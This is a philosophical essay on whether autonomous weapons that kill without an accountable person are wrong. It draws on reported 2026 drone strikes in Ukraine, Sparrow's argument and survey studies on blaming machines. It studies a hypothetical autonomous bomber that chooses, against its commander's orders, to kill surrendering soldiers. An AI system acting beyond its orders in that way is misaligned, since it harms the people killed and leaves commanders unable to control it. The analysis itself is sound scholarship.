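# Killing without an accountable person: the moral objection, and the reply that it already happens

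## What the objection is, and what counts as having no accountable person

Many people believe that when one person decides another should die, some human being must be able to explain the decision and take the blame if the explanation is bad. Philosophers, lawyers and campaigners have used this belief to object to autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person approving each attack. A common reply is that many people already die, in war and elsewhere, without anyone answering for it, so the new weapons only repeat what everyone tolerates. For most of its history the dispute relied on imagined cases, but in 2026 journalists reported two real ones, both from the war in Ukraine.

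### Two reports from Ukraine

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported on a test held about two years earlier near the towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Its source, whom Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes as a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, was the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. According to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian retelling of his interview, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to the front in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they searched a set area and attacked whatever their recognition software picked out. The operators had no video and could not intervene. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’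 drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Piloted drones checked the area afterwards, and the tally was "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The only source for this account is Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones. There is no recording of the attack, and an inspection afterwards can find bodies and a wrecked truck but cannot show what the software identified them as. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and official Ukrainian policy forbids the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy's present company had no part in the test, according to РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*, and the published accounts name neither the unit that flew the drones nor the officer who ordered it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) treats the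 Bakhmut killings as fact, but they are better treated as a claim, since no outsider has checked them. There may also have been an earlier case. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone may have attacked soldiers in Libya on its own, but nobody confirmed a death.

The evidence for the strike in the city of Zaporizhzhia is much stronger, at least for the fact that it happened. On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station. prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* reported the regional governor's first count of two dead and nine injured. The death toll later rose to three. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* names the dead: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

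The separate claim that the drone picked its own target comes from a New York Times investigation of August 2026, which relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's summary of it, *NYT* (2026), lists the evidence. The drones that struck the city carried cameras but no antenna for contact with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which gave off radio signals. Investigators found a small, unencrypted Nvidia computer inside, a Jetson Orin, so they could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code that listed the kinds of object it should attack.

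Of these items, only the code points to software that selects a target, and the public depends on one side in the war for what the code contains. The missing antenna shows that nobody was steering, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need one either. The reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the article. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, nevertheless called it the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians under fully autonomous targeting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

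At Bakhmut, if the story is true, someone decided that the drones should destroy everything they could recognise in an area, but no one chose the particular soldiers who were killed. At Zaporizhzhia, not even the software chose the victims. According to Tom's Hardware, human operators sent the drone to the petrol station, and the software was to choose the exact aim point, such as a propane tank. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded beside people sheltering below.

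This makes Zaporizhzhia a less clear example of the objection than the headlines suggest. Someone chose to send an explosive drone at a city petrol station in the afternoon, and that person can fairly be asked about the civilians nearby. Bakhmut is a clearer example, but the evidence for it is thin, and the dead were enemy soldiers, whom the laws of war generally permit a soldier to kill.

### Weapons that select and software that advises

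An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have never agreed on a definition, but Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the philosophical debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), finds that most writers mean roughly this. Even a simple machine can meet this definition. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on the subject, gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given zone. The gun qualifies, even though a commander can switch it off, because no person picks the targets while it is on.

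A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets while a human formally approves each attack, so on paper a person always makes the decision. That person has meaningful human control if they understand and influence the attack enough to be responsible for it. Whether they do depends on how much they know and how long they have to decide. The pace of attacks can be high. US Central Command claimed that American forces, with help from AI systems, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their campaign against Iran in early 2026.

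Many drones in Ukraine belong to neither group. An operator picks the target, and machine vision locks onto it for the last stretch of the flight. Meduza calls this the only large-scale use of machine vision in the war's drone attacks until now. Because a human chose the target, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense above, even if it needs little help to reach the target.

### Four ways of being on the hook

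"Someone must answer for it" can mean several things, and a single wrongful strike is enough to show the differences. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej imagines a weapon that keeps learning in the field and mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. Areej worries that responsibility could get lost among the commander who approved the weapon's use, the operator who switched it on, its designer, the engineers who developed its model, and the body that certified it as fit for service. The discussion here assumes that the driver of the vehicle dies and considers only the commander.

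Suppose she had read test reports in which the software confused vans with armoured cars, and launched anyway. Then she is morally responsible for the death, meaning that it can be fair to blame her for it.

If instead the tests had been clean and she had taken every precaution, blame might be out of place, but the driver's family could still rightly ask her why she sent that weapon down that road at that hour, and she would owe them a reply. This is answerability, which means being the person who can rightly be asked to explain and justify an act, whether or not blame follows.

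Accountability exists only when somebody entitled to ask, such as a military court, actually calls the commander to answer and can impose consequences. If the army drops the case against the careless commander, she is still responsible and answerable, but she is accountable to nobody. Liability is a legal duty to bear punishment or pay compensation, and it does not require moral fault. A statute could oblige the state to pay the driver's family even if everyone had been careful.

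Writers on autonomous weapons do not distinguish these strictly. Oimann notes that people can be morally responsible without being accountable, and vice versa, but also that criminal law mostly presupposes moral wrong, which is one reason the philosophical and legal discussions get mixed together. But the choice of word matters, because a state that paid promptly for every mistake its drones made would fully meet a demand for liability, and the family would still have nobody to put their question to.

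### Two kinds of gap, and two things that look like them

A responsibility gap is a wrongful death for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. An enforcement gap is a wrongful death for which it would be fair to hold someone responsible, but nobody does. In the story above, the army leaves an enforcement gap when it closes the file on the careless commander.

Oimann draws a related distinction between easy and hard cases. In an easy case, an engineer programs a weapon to hunt civilians, or an operator launches it to carry out an unlawful attack. That person is responsible, and the weapon is just the tool of a crime. In a hard case, the weapon does harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. Only hard cases can be responsibility gaps. An easy case can still end with nobody punished, and the result may look the same to the victim's family, but this is an enforcement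 gap, which more prosecutors, or more honest ones, could close. They couldn't close a responsibility gap, because there is nobody they could fairly charge.

A gap in responsibility is easily confused with a gap in enforcement. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a widening "enforcement gap" and gives the example of a commander who is unlikely to be prosecuted after launching a drone that kills unforeseeably and out of anyone's sight. If the death really was unforeseeable and the commander took due care, prosecution would be unfair, and the gap is one of responsibility. If the commander should have foreseen the death, the gap is the fault of those who fail to prosecute.

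Sometimes a person is responsible for a killing but there isn't enough evidence to identify them, as when a sniper shoots a civilian and slips away. Small Wars Journal observes that a drone with no data link may leave no operator log or video, so autonomous weapons could make such cases more frequent without creating any responsibility gaps. On Oimann's reading, the problem of many hands is not a responsibility gap either. This is the difficulty of finding anyone responsible for a harm to which many people each contributed a little. Oimann argues that one can still hold the group responsible even where it seems unfair to single out a member.

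Blameless accidents are harder to separate from responsibility gaps. Oimann relays an example from the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Engineers build a bridge to a sound standard that doesn't cover a once-in-a-century rainstorm, because guarding against one would cost too much. The storm comes and people die. Perhaps nobody is responsible, and nobody did wrong either. By contrast, in the central case of *Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007), the paper that made this objection famous, an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms, knowing that they want to surrender. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge a war crime. The contrast suggests that we can separate accidents from responsibility gaps by asking whether anyone would have done wrong in causing the death if a person had chosen the same target.

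The test works well for Sparrow's bomber and less well for Areej's vehicle. A careful soldier who honestly mistakes a van for an armoured car is not a criminal, so when software makes the same mistake after equally careful preparation, "accident" may be the right word. Some philosophers think the word fits every supposed gap. Sparrow grants that accidents happen in war and that nobody may be responsible for them, but objects to choosing a type of weapon that typically leaves no one responsible.

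### Killing a person and killing whoever fits

A commander who orders a sniper to kill a particular officer has that person in mind. A commander who orders the destruction of every vehicle beyond a river chooses a description and an area, and the victims are whoever happens to match. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says the operators at Zaporizhzhia "selected a target category, not a victim", and the same is true of the Bakhmut test as Kokhanovskyy describes it.

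Long before they had software, armies killed whoever fit a description, without knowing who they were. A gunner does this when he shells a trench without knowing who is in it, and a landmine does it for years after the soldier who buried it has left. Sparrow counts mines among the weapons that break the condition, because nobody who uses them takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed.

A decision to kill can be split into two steps. Somebody settles the description of the target, and then somebody or something judges that a particular person fits it. A soldier with orders to fire on armed men crossing a line makes the second judgement himself, and can be asked about it. With an autonomous weapon, the software makes it. The officer who settled the description can still answer for whether it was too loose, whether the area held civilians, and how long the weapon stayed active. The objection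 applies to the second step. How much is left to the software at that step varies enormously. A drone that looks for one type of radar in an empty desert leaves little to it. LOCAAS, an American munition that Sparrow describes from the plans of the time, was to search 33 square miles for several kinds of target and choose the form of its own warhead for each.

Autonomous weapons also don't always kill by description. Operators could give one an image of a named man's face and send it to find and kill him. A human would then have decided that this man should die, but if the software killed a stranger who resembled him, nobody would have decided that the stranger should die.

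### The objection and the reply

The objection fits in three lines:

1. A killing needs someone who can answer for it.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills, there is no such person.
3. So killing with autonomous weapons is wrong.

Line 1 has a narrow and a wide version. The narrow one covers only wrongful deaths, such as those of civilians or of soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow holds the wide one, that it must be possible to hold someone responsible for every enemy death. He treats it as part of jus in bello, the moral and legal rules on how a war may be fought, regardless of which side is right to fight it. Only the wide version covers the soldiers at Bakhmut, assuming they were fighting when they died. Both versions require only that it be possible to hold someone responsible, so an army that covers up a massacre does not violate line 1 by doing so, though it may violate other rules.

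The existing-practice reply is that deaths with no one to answer for them are already common and tolerated, so they give no special reason to object to autonomous weapons. Oimann finds it in the work of Patrick Taylor Smith, who argues that accountability gaps also arise with human fighters, and of Dan Saxon, who points to the gaps that people accept with other complex weaponry. Someone who makes this reply can accept line 2 but rejects the step to line 3, because anyone who takes that step would also have to condemn a good deal of ordinary warfare.

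Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) brought that term into the discussion of machines. He argued that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot in principle predict what the machines will do, so nobody can hold them responsible for it. Society must therefore either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with the gap. Three years later Sparrow applied the idea to weapons. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that there was still no accepted solution.

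The weapons in those early arguments were more sophisticated than the ones in the news. Sparrow had in mind machines that learn from experience and act on something like beliefs and desires of their own. He set aside "fire and forget" munitions because he thought they raised the same ethical questions as other long-range weapons. A drone with software for recognising propane tanks seems much closer to those munitions than to his bomber. So unless Line 2 has an argument that also holds for simple machines, the objection is mostly about weapons that nobody has built yet.

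## Why a killing should have someone who answers for it

Sparrow gives four reasons for his first premise, that it must be possible to hold someone responsible for every enemy death, and especially for the deaths of civilians. Respect for an enemy requires that somebody take responsibility for killing him. His relatives are entitled to know who killed him and why. The rules of war only work if they apply to someone. And if nobody can work out who is responsible for a war crime, nobody can prosecute it, which would have disastrous effects on how armies fight.

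These reasons can be accepted or rejected separately. Only one of them requires a culprit. An honest explanation would do much to satisfy two of the others, and in some cases a state could give one without naming anyone.

### Respect for the dead

Sparrow says we treat an enemy "like vermin" if no one accepts responsibility for killing them, or could be made to. The comparison doesn't quite fit his argument. When a pest controller poisons rats, everybody knows who did it. It is extermination because he doesn't think he owes anyone a justification for their deaths. So a killing can have a responsible person and still be disrespectful. This is consistent with Sparrow's claim, which is only that respect requires a responsible person. But his comparison suggests that a disrespectful killing lacks answerability, meaning someone prepared to justify it, whether or not that person is to blame.

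Sparrow's condition also covers ordinary combat deaths. Normally nobody did wrong in these, so nobody is to blame even when a human pulled the trigger. Respect could therefore require at most that somebody decided on the killing and will stand by that decision.

Blame matters more when the death was wrongful. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter that argues against both of Sparrow's premises, explains that someone who violates another person's dignity acts as though that person didn't count. Punishing the offender publicly contradicts him, though it doesn't undo the harm. The chapter then denies that affirming the victim mattered requires someone to punish, because there are other ways to do it, such as a funeral.

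The funeral is a weak example because a dead soldier's own side usually buries him, and nobody doubted that they valued him. Sparrow asks whether the people who killed him did. But the killers could also record the death, return the body, investigate, publish what they found and apologise. A state can do all of this without finding a culprit, so it could go a long way towards showing respect for someone its weapons wrongly killed, though the apology would sound hollow if it sent out the same weapon the next day. Money alone would not be enough, because an army also pays for property it destroys, such as a farmer's cow.

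### What the relatives can ask

Sparrow says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. This does not entitle them to see anyone punished, since a mother could get a complete answer and learn that her son was a lawful target.

There is some evidence that people expect reasons from whoever makes a serious decision, human or not. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two experiments with 200 people each, using real bail cases from Florida. In one experiment, a human or software advised on bail, and in the other, a human or software made the decision. Participants expected a justification from both humans and software. Deciding bail is very different from killing, but it does determine whether someone goes to jail.

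In the earlier case of the van that a weapon mistakes for an armoured car, an inquiry might establish which features of the image caused the mistake, and the commander could explain her orders. The only thing missing would be a person who looked at this driver and judged him to be a target. Sparrow seems to think the driver's family is entitled to that too, but he doesn't argue for it. A family who learns that a tired sergeant misread a screen doesn't obviously know more than a family who learns that a program made the error. But the first family has someone to be angry with, and perhaps one day to forgive, which an inquiry report can't give them.

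A state is well placed to provide the explanation, since it keeps the records and will still exist after the commander retires, but it doesn't provide one by paying compensation.

### Rules need someone to follow them

The principle of discrimination requires fighters to distinguish legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. Sparrow points out that this assumes we can identify who is responsible for an attack that may violate it. An avalanche that kills civilians breaks no rule, because avalanches cannot follow rules. If autonomous weapons were like avalanches, the laws of war would not restrict whom they kill.

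But someone releases the weapon, and the rules can apply to that person. A commander can have a duty not to release it where there are civilians whom the software can't recognise. For the rules to apply, someone must have a duty before the attack, whether or not there is a culprit afterwards. A state can also have such duties, as it does under any treaty it signs. Explanations and compensation aren't relevant here because they come after the attack.

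Sparrow's bomber, which knowingly kills surrendering soldiers, is a harder case. Suppose its commander sent it against a legitimate target and its programmers took every care. Then the rules forbid what happened, but no person has broken them. Whether that matters depends on what the rules are for. If they are meant only to protect soldiers who surrender, a machine that spared them more reliably than frightened young soldiers do would be an improvement, whether or not anyone was responsible for what it did. But if the rules are also meant to govern how people treat their enemies, nobody is following them even when the machine spares those who surrender.

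### Deterrence

Deterrence is the only one of the four reasons that depends on blame, because it works only if someone fears the consequences. Campaigners rely on it heavily. Bonnie Docherty, a researcher, said that "no accountability means no deterrence of future crimes" when she summed up *Mind the Gap*, a Human Rights Watch report that calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

The philosopher Peter Königs disagrees, according to Champagne's reply to him, *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025). Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur, and he thinks the most compelling worry about them is that people who can't be blamed will have no reason to prevent harm. But he argues that a careless manufacturer or a malicious operator is as blameworthy as ever, and so has as much reason to prevent it as before. On his view, true gaps arise only when nobody should have acted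 differently, so there was nobody to deter.

Champagne replies that Königs hasn't taken autonomy seriously, since even a company run by morally faultless people would have no control over what a truly autonomous machine did. People also usually discover that a manufacturer was negligent because its product malfunctioned. If nothing links the malfunction to anything the manufacturer did, the malfunction is no longer evidence of negligence.

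His first point is fairly weak. Someone who knowingly sends out a weapon that nobody can predict may already deserve blame, and Champagne himself suggests that we either keep such machines out of use or make the people who release them answer for it. His point about evidence is stronger. A court has to separate the careless from the careful afterwards, and a careless developer of an unpredictable machine can always say that nobody could have known what it would do. There might then be few true responsibility gaps, where nobody is to blame, but many enforcement gaps, where blame can't be proved, and the law wouldn't deter anyone in either case.

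*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that prevention doesn't need punishment. If Amazon's software wrongly blocks a worker's account, a programmer may be able to correct the fault so that it doesn't happen again. This works as long as the people who control the software want to fix it. An army has a weaker motive to fix a fault that kills civilians on the other side.

If a state had to pay compensation for every wrongful death its weapons caused, regardless of fault, and the payments were large enough for its defence ministry to notice, its engineers would be under pressure to correct even mistakes for which no one deserved blame. Deterrence seems to be the reason that most clearly calls for a guilty person, but it is also the one for which money would be the best substitute, at least where the relatives have enough evidence to make a claim.

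### Accidents and mines

Sparrow rules out only means of war that make it *typically* impossible to identify the people responsible for the casualties or to hold them responsible. The word "typically" allows for accidents, which he calls regrettable failures to live up to the principles of just fighting.

Sparrow doesn't say whether "typically" refers to all the deaths a weapon causes or only to the wrongful ones. Suppose a type of drone kills 1,000 people. Of these, 990 are soldiers its commanders meant it to attack, and the commanders can answer for those deaths. The other ten are civilians whom the software mistook for soldiers, although everyone had been careful. The drone passes Sparrow's test if we count all the deaths, because the ten are rare accidents, but it fails if we count only the wrongful ones, because nobody is responsible for any of them. The first reading seems closer to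 Sparrow's text, since his condition covers all enemy deaths, but the second fits better with his worry about war crimes.

His wording also covers more than responsibility gaps. If an army used a weapon that left no trace of who had sent it, the sender would be fully to blame, but the weapon would still fail the test because it would typically be impossible to identify the sender.

Anti-personnel mines are Sparrow's main example of a weapon that fails this requirement. The traditional complaint is that they go off whether a soldier or a child steps on them. Sparrow's own objection is that chance determines which civilians die, and that an army shows it doesn't care by using mines.

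Yet a soldier who buries mines on the path to a village well is plainly to blame when a child steps on one, because he knew that people walked there. Sparrow similarly says that an officer who orders an artillery bombardment accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place, and remains responsible if they kill someone he didn't intend to kill. A mine may go off much later than a shell, and after ten years it may be hard to find out who laid it, but that person is still to blame.

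So mines don't usually create responsibility gaps, but no one decides that a mine's particular victim should die. If this is what Sparrow objects to, his premise is much more demanding than it first appears, because it requires someone to have chosen the victim, not only to be responsible for the death.

Nobody chooses who is killed by a mine, whether it lies on a path civilians take to a well or in a fenced stretch of empty desert where only an advancing army would tread on it. But laying mines in the desert seems far less objectionable. This suggests that mines are wrong mostly because they endanger civilians, and only a little because nobody chooses the victims.

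### Whether a gap can be harmless

Königs concludes that responsibility gaps may exist but we need not be too concerned about them. Champagne thinks nobody can coherently say this. A hurricane far out at sea might trouble no one, he argues, but there can't be a calamity that troubles no one, because a calamity is by definition bad. He thinks a responsibility gap is also bad by definition, because it is good to be able to assign responsibility and a gap means that we can't. If Matthias had called his discovery the "responsibility problem", nobody would have thought to accept that it exists but deny that it is a problem.

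This argument is about the word "gap", which Königs could stop using. He could say instead that machines will sometimes kill people without anybody being to blame, and that these deaths are no worse than others for which nobody is to blame. The definition of "gap" gives no reason to think he'd be wrong. Champagne concludes only that the responsibility gap is at least a problem in the way the mind-body problem is, though he adds that the responsibility gap gets people hurt. That conclusion falls well short of showing that armies mustn't use a weapon.

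Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading moral theories allow us to assign and how much, by our robust intuitions, someone should bear. Such a gap always troubles someone, because the definition includes the intuition. But when a theory and an intuition conflict, the intuition may be mistaken.

Some of the practical harms don't depend on the definition. According to *Responsibility Gaps*, people who suffer harm may find it difficult to get compensation, or even an apology or an explanation. These are real losses, and a government could do something about them without first settling whom to blame. The handbook chapter concludes only that prevention and respect don't, by themselves, make a gap a moral tragedy. It doesn't claim that the lack of a responsible person never matters.

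### The wish to punish someone

People may mind a gap in responsibility very much, even if they have no good reason to. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argued that increasing use of robots could lead to a retribution gap, in which people want retribution for a harm but nobody is an appropriate target. He thought this would be much harder to close than a gap in liability. Although an insurer can pay the damages someone else owes, it can't deserve punishment in their place.

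Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, lay out the argument, which starts from the claim that responsibility gaps can occur. Danaher adds that when something causes harm, people want to hold somebody responsible and punish them. If both claims are true, people will sometimes look for a culprit who doesn't exist.

Danaher feared that people would find someone to blame anyway. They might turn on a programmer who had taken every precaution, or blame the robot and let a guilty commander off, which a manufacturer with something to hide could encourage. If the wish to punish went unsatisfied often enough, people might lose trust in the law. Danaher also believes that retribution is the right attitude to wrongdoing, so he worried that such cases would help those who want to abandon it. Kneer and Christen think his account of why people punish is too simple.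 Some research suggests that people punish at least partly for pro-social reasons, not just because wrongdoers deserve it.

Danaher's argument, unlike Sparrow's, predicts trouble among the living, and it would do so even if the dead were not owed a killer who can be held responsible. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, goes further and argues that the wish for retribution can't justify punishing anyone when there is no clear candidate for blame. He compares the wish to an implicit bias that people should take responsibility for having. On his view, anger after a robot's mistake isn't evidence that somebody deserves it. A government would still have to deal with that anger, which could be a practical reason to avoid weapons that provoke it.

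Danaher later came to think that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option does serious moral harm, and whoever chooses has to live with it. Letting a machine choose could relieve people of that burden, but only if nobody then holds a human responsible. The idea is attractive for a doctor deciding which of two patients gets the last ventilator. It is less attractive in war, where the burden helps restrain people from killing and a commander relieved of it may order more deaths.

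### Whom people blame

Kneer and Christen based a questionnaire on Sparrow's bomber to test whether people look for someone to blame. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, they recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 after excluding those who were not native speakers, failed an attention check or answered too quickly. Each participant read about General Smith, who sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and a pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot is Woods, an experienced human, in one version and EMEX2, an autonomous AI system, in the other. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

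Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held EMEX2 less morally responsible than Woods, but they did not treat it as a mere tool. Its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany and close to it in Japan. Participants held the general more responsible when he sent the machine. Americans and Germans clearly held him responsible only in that version, while the Japanese did so in both. When Kneer and Christen combined the ratings for the general and the pilot, the pair's responsibility was about the same whether the pilot was a human or a machine.

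The paper concludes from this that people partly excuse commanders who work with autonomous systems, but its results suggest otherwise, because the general got more of the blame with EMEX2 than with Woods. He still got less than Woods did, so the participants held no human as responsible in the version without a human pilot as they held Woods in the other. Sparrow would have to say that the participants were blaming a general who didn't deserve it. Someone who thinks that commanders are responsible for their weapons would say that the participants were right to blame the general but wrong about the machine.

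Kneer and Christen didn't ask whether anyone should be punished, but Lima, Cha and colleagues did in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020). They surveyed 3,315 Americans and, in a smaller survey, a demographically representative sample of 244 people. Participants read about a harmful act in medicine or war by a human, a robot or an AI program. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average wish to punish was 2.41 for humans and 1.42 for machines. The score for machines is high given that participants considered them barely aware of what they were doing (0.54 on the same scale). However, a substantial number of participants assigned the machines no punishment.

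Participants also tended to deny that punishing a machine would deter it or amount to retribution. They did think a machine could learn from its mistakes, but those who believed this most strongly were no keener to punish it. The paper takes the findings to support Danaher. They do support his main point, that people want to punish when there is no suitable target, but they also make his explanation look incomplete. People who want to punish a machine but don't believe this would be retribution must want something else as well.

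The participants wanted to punish not only the machine but also the people and companies associated with it, such as the manufacturer. Lima and Cha's team didn't test whether punishing the manufacturer would make people less eager to punish the machine. We would need to know that to predict whether a fine or a court case could satisfy the public after a wrongful killing.

People blame machines more in some experiments than in others. In the bail experiments, participants blamed software and humans to a similar degree. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) reports that people blamed automated drivers substantially for crashes, often as much as they blamed human drivers. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants generally blamed robots somewhat less than humans. Oddly, they blamed robots less when the robots' actions led to harm than when they didn't.

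The same study included a company, and participants blamed it about as much as they blamed an individual person. This may be the most useful result for deciding who should answer for a killing, because it suggests that people can accept blaming an organisation. However, a company is not an army, and nobody in the study was mourning a relative. People also distinguish between blaming and paying. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites earlier research in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected the developers to pay more.

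### What a survey can show about a moral premise

The experiments refute Sparrow's remark that we typically baulk at the idea of a morally responsible machine, since many participants did not. But his case against punishing machines rests on his belief that they can't suffer, which a survey can't settle.

Whether surveys can tell us who is responsible depends on what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), describe two views. On the first, people are responsible if they had certain capacities, such as control over what they did and knowledge of its effects, regardless of what anybody thinks of them. Sparrow holds a view of this kind, so for him the participants who blamed the general might be mistaken. The second goes back to a 1962 paper by the philosopher Peter Strawson, who argued that our practice of holding each other responsible, through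 feelings such as resentment, makes people responsible. If he was right, whom people actually resent is relevant, but a majority still can't make someone responsible just by resenting them. If most people began to blame small children, the children would not become responsible, because the resentment would not be fitting.

These experiments tested who people think is responsible when a machine kills, but not Sparrow's first premise, that somebody has to be. To test that, a researcher could describe two strikes with the same number of deaths and the same precautions, and state that nobody was responsible for one of them. If participants judged that one to be worse, it would show that many people share Sparrow's premise, but not that the premise is true. It would also help to ask some people who had lost a relative in a war, since one of his four reasons is about them, and most participants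 so far have read a short story online about the deaths of strangers.

### The separate complaint about dignity

Some people object to autonomous weapons because a machine doesn't understand what death is, or that there is a person in front of it, and they think nobody should die by the decision of something that doesn't understand this. Philosophers usually call this the dignity objection. It has nothing to do with who answers for the killing afterwards, but it's easy to confuse with Sparrow's point about respect, because both are about treating the victim as someone who matters.

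Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children can make decisions in battle, but they can't grasp the full moral meaning of what they do, so it is wrong to punish them. It is also difficult to hold the adults who send them responsible, because those adults don't control them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the same example to reach the opposite conclusion, that the officer who gives a child a gun is responsible for the civilians the child kills.

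Suppose the chapter is right. The officer accepts all the blame, a court convicts him, and he explains himself to every family. The complaint that nobody answers for the deaths no longer applies. But the civilians were still killed by someone who didn't understand what he was taking from them, and anyone troubled by that has no reason to be less troubled now. Similarly, a commander could sign a document accepting responsibility for everything a drone did, and the drone would understand no more than it did before.

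Conversely, a careful soldier who mistakes a van for an armoured car knows that he is killing people, even if neither he nor anyone else is to blame for the mistake. In that case the driver's family has no culprit, but they can't complain that the killer didn't understand what killing is.

A law that made commanders answer for their drones would therefore not satisfy someone whose real concern was dignity. The reply that killings without an accountable person already happen would not, as it stands, satisfy them either. A similar reply to the dignity objection would need examples of killings that people already tolerate even though nobody who understood death judged the victim to be a target. Anti-personnel mines are the most obvious candidate, but most states have agreed to ban them.

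## Whether an autonomous weapon leaves nobody responsible

The second line of the objection is that when an autonomous weapon kills, no human can answer for the death. Sparrow argues for this by describing a killing, going through everyone who might be responsible, and concluding that it would be unfair to blame any of them.

His example is an autonomous aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers, and he adds details so that nobody can call it an accident. The machine kills them for a reason, not because it misread its orders or mistook the soldiers for something else, though the reason couldn't justify the killing. Perhaps guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or perhaps the machine wants revenge for other robots that the enemy destroyed.

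### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow accepts that a programmer is to blame if his carelessness makes the weapon do something it was not supposed to do. But the programmer may have told the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army took that risk by using it. He may also have built a machine that learns, so that its decisions eventually depend as much on its experience as on his code. Sparrow thinks blaming him would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

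The commander seems responsible because she sent the weapon out knowing that it might go wrong. Armies prefer this answer, and people already hold an officer responsible when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts the comparison for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but not for one that really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders influence what such a weapon does without determining it. He argues that blaming her becomes less fair the more the weapon chooses for itself.

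The only remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow says that only something that can be punished can be morally responsible, and that punishment requires suffering. An army could lock the machine up, give it electric shocks or destroy it, but none of this would punish it if it felt nothing. A grieving relative wouldn't be satisfied to hear that the machine was "suffering" because it couldn't go online to play chess. Punishment would also require us to feel that we had seriously wronged the machine if it later turned out to be innocent. A machine that met these conditions would be a person, and an army would gain little by risking its life instead of a human soldier's.

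### Between a tool and a person

Sparrow places autonomous weapons on a range. Things with little or no autonomy, such as artillery shells, are at one end, and whoever uses them is responsible for what they do. Full moral agents are at the other end and are responsible for their own actions. He thinks there are beings in between whose actions we can no longer attribute to the people who set them in motion, but who are not responsible for those actions either.

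Child soldiers are his example of the middle. He says the difficulty is that a child whom an officer sends to assassinate someone might choose to kill somebody else, and the officer does not control that choice. The difficulty isn't that child soldiers are unreliable, since the child might be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height.

The example of child soldiers supports Sparrow's argument less than it seems to. His argument depends on the commander having done nothing wrong by sending the weapon, but sending a child into battle is always wrong.

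A dog is a better comparison. Suppose a police officer releases a well-trained dog to chase a burglar, and it bites a passer-by. People would ask whether the street was crowded and whether the dog had bitten anyone before. Nobody would excuse a careless officer on the ground that the dog had decided to bite. People might not blame a careful officer, but the reason would be his care more than the dog's decision.

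Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, notices a similar difficulty. He uses the term "merely minimal agents" for beings that can form beliefs, decide and act but can't be responsible. He defines responsibility gaps as the result of what such agents do, and admits that, by this definition, animals' actions seem to create gaps too. He also hesitates to say that gaps are a moral problem in themselves.

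### Control and foresight

Sparrow's argument relies on the premise that a person is responsible for a death only if she had control over whether it happened and could have foreseen it. He says programmers can't be responsible for outcomes they "could neither control nor predict".

In his treatment of artillery, an officer foresees enough to be held responsible just by knowing that some shells go astray. The commander of an autonomous weapon often knows as much about her weapon. So his case against blaming her must rest mainly on the claim that the machine's choice takes control away from her.

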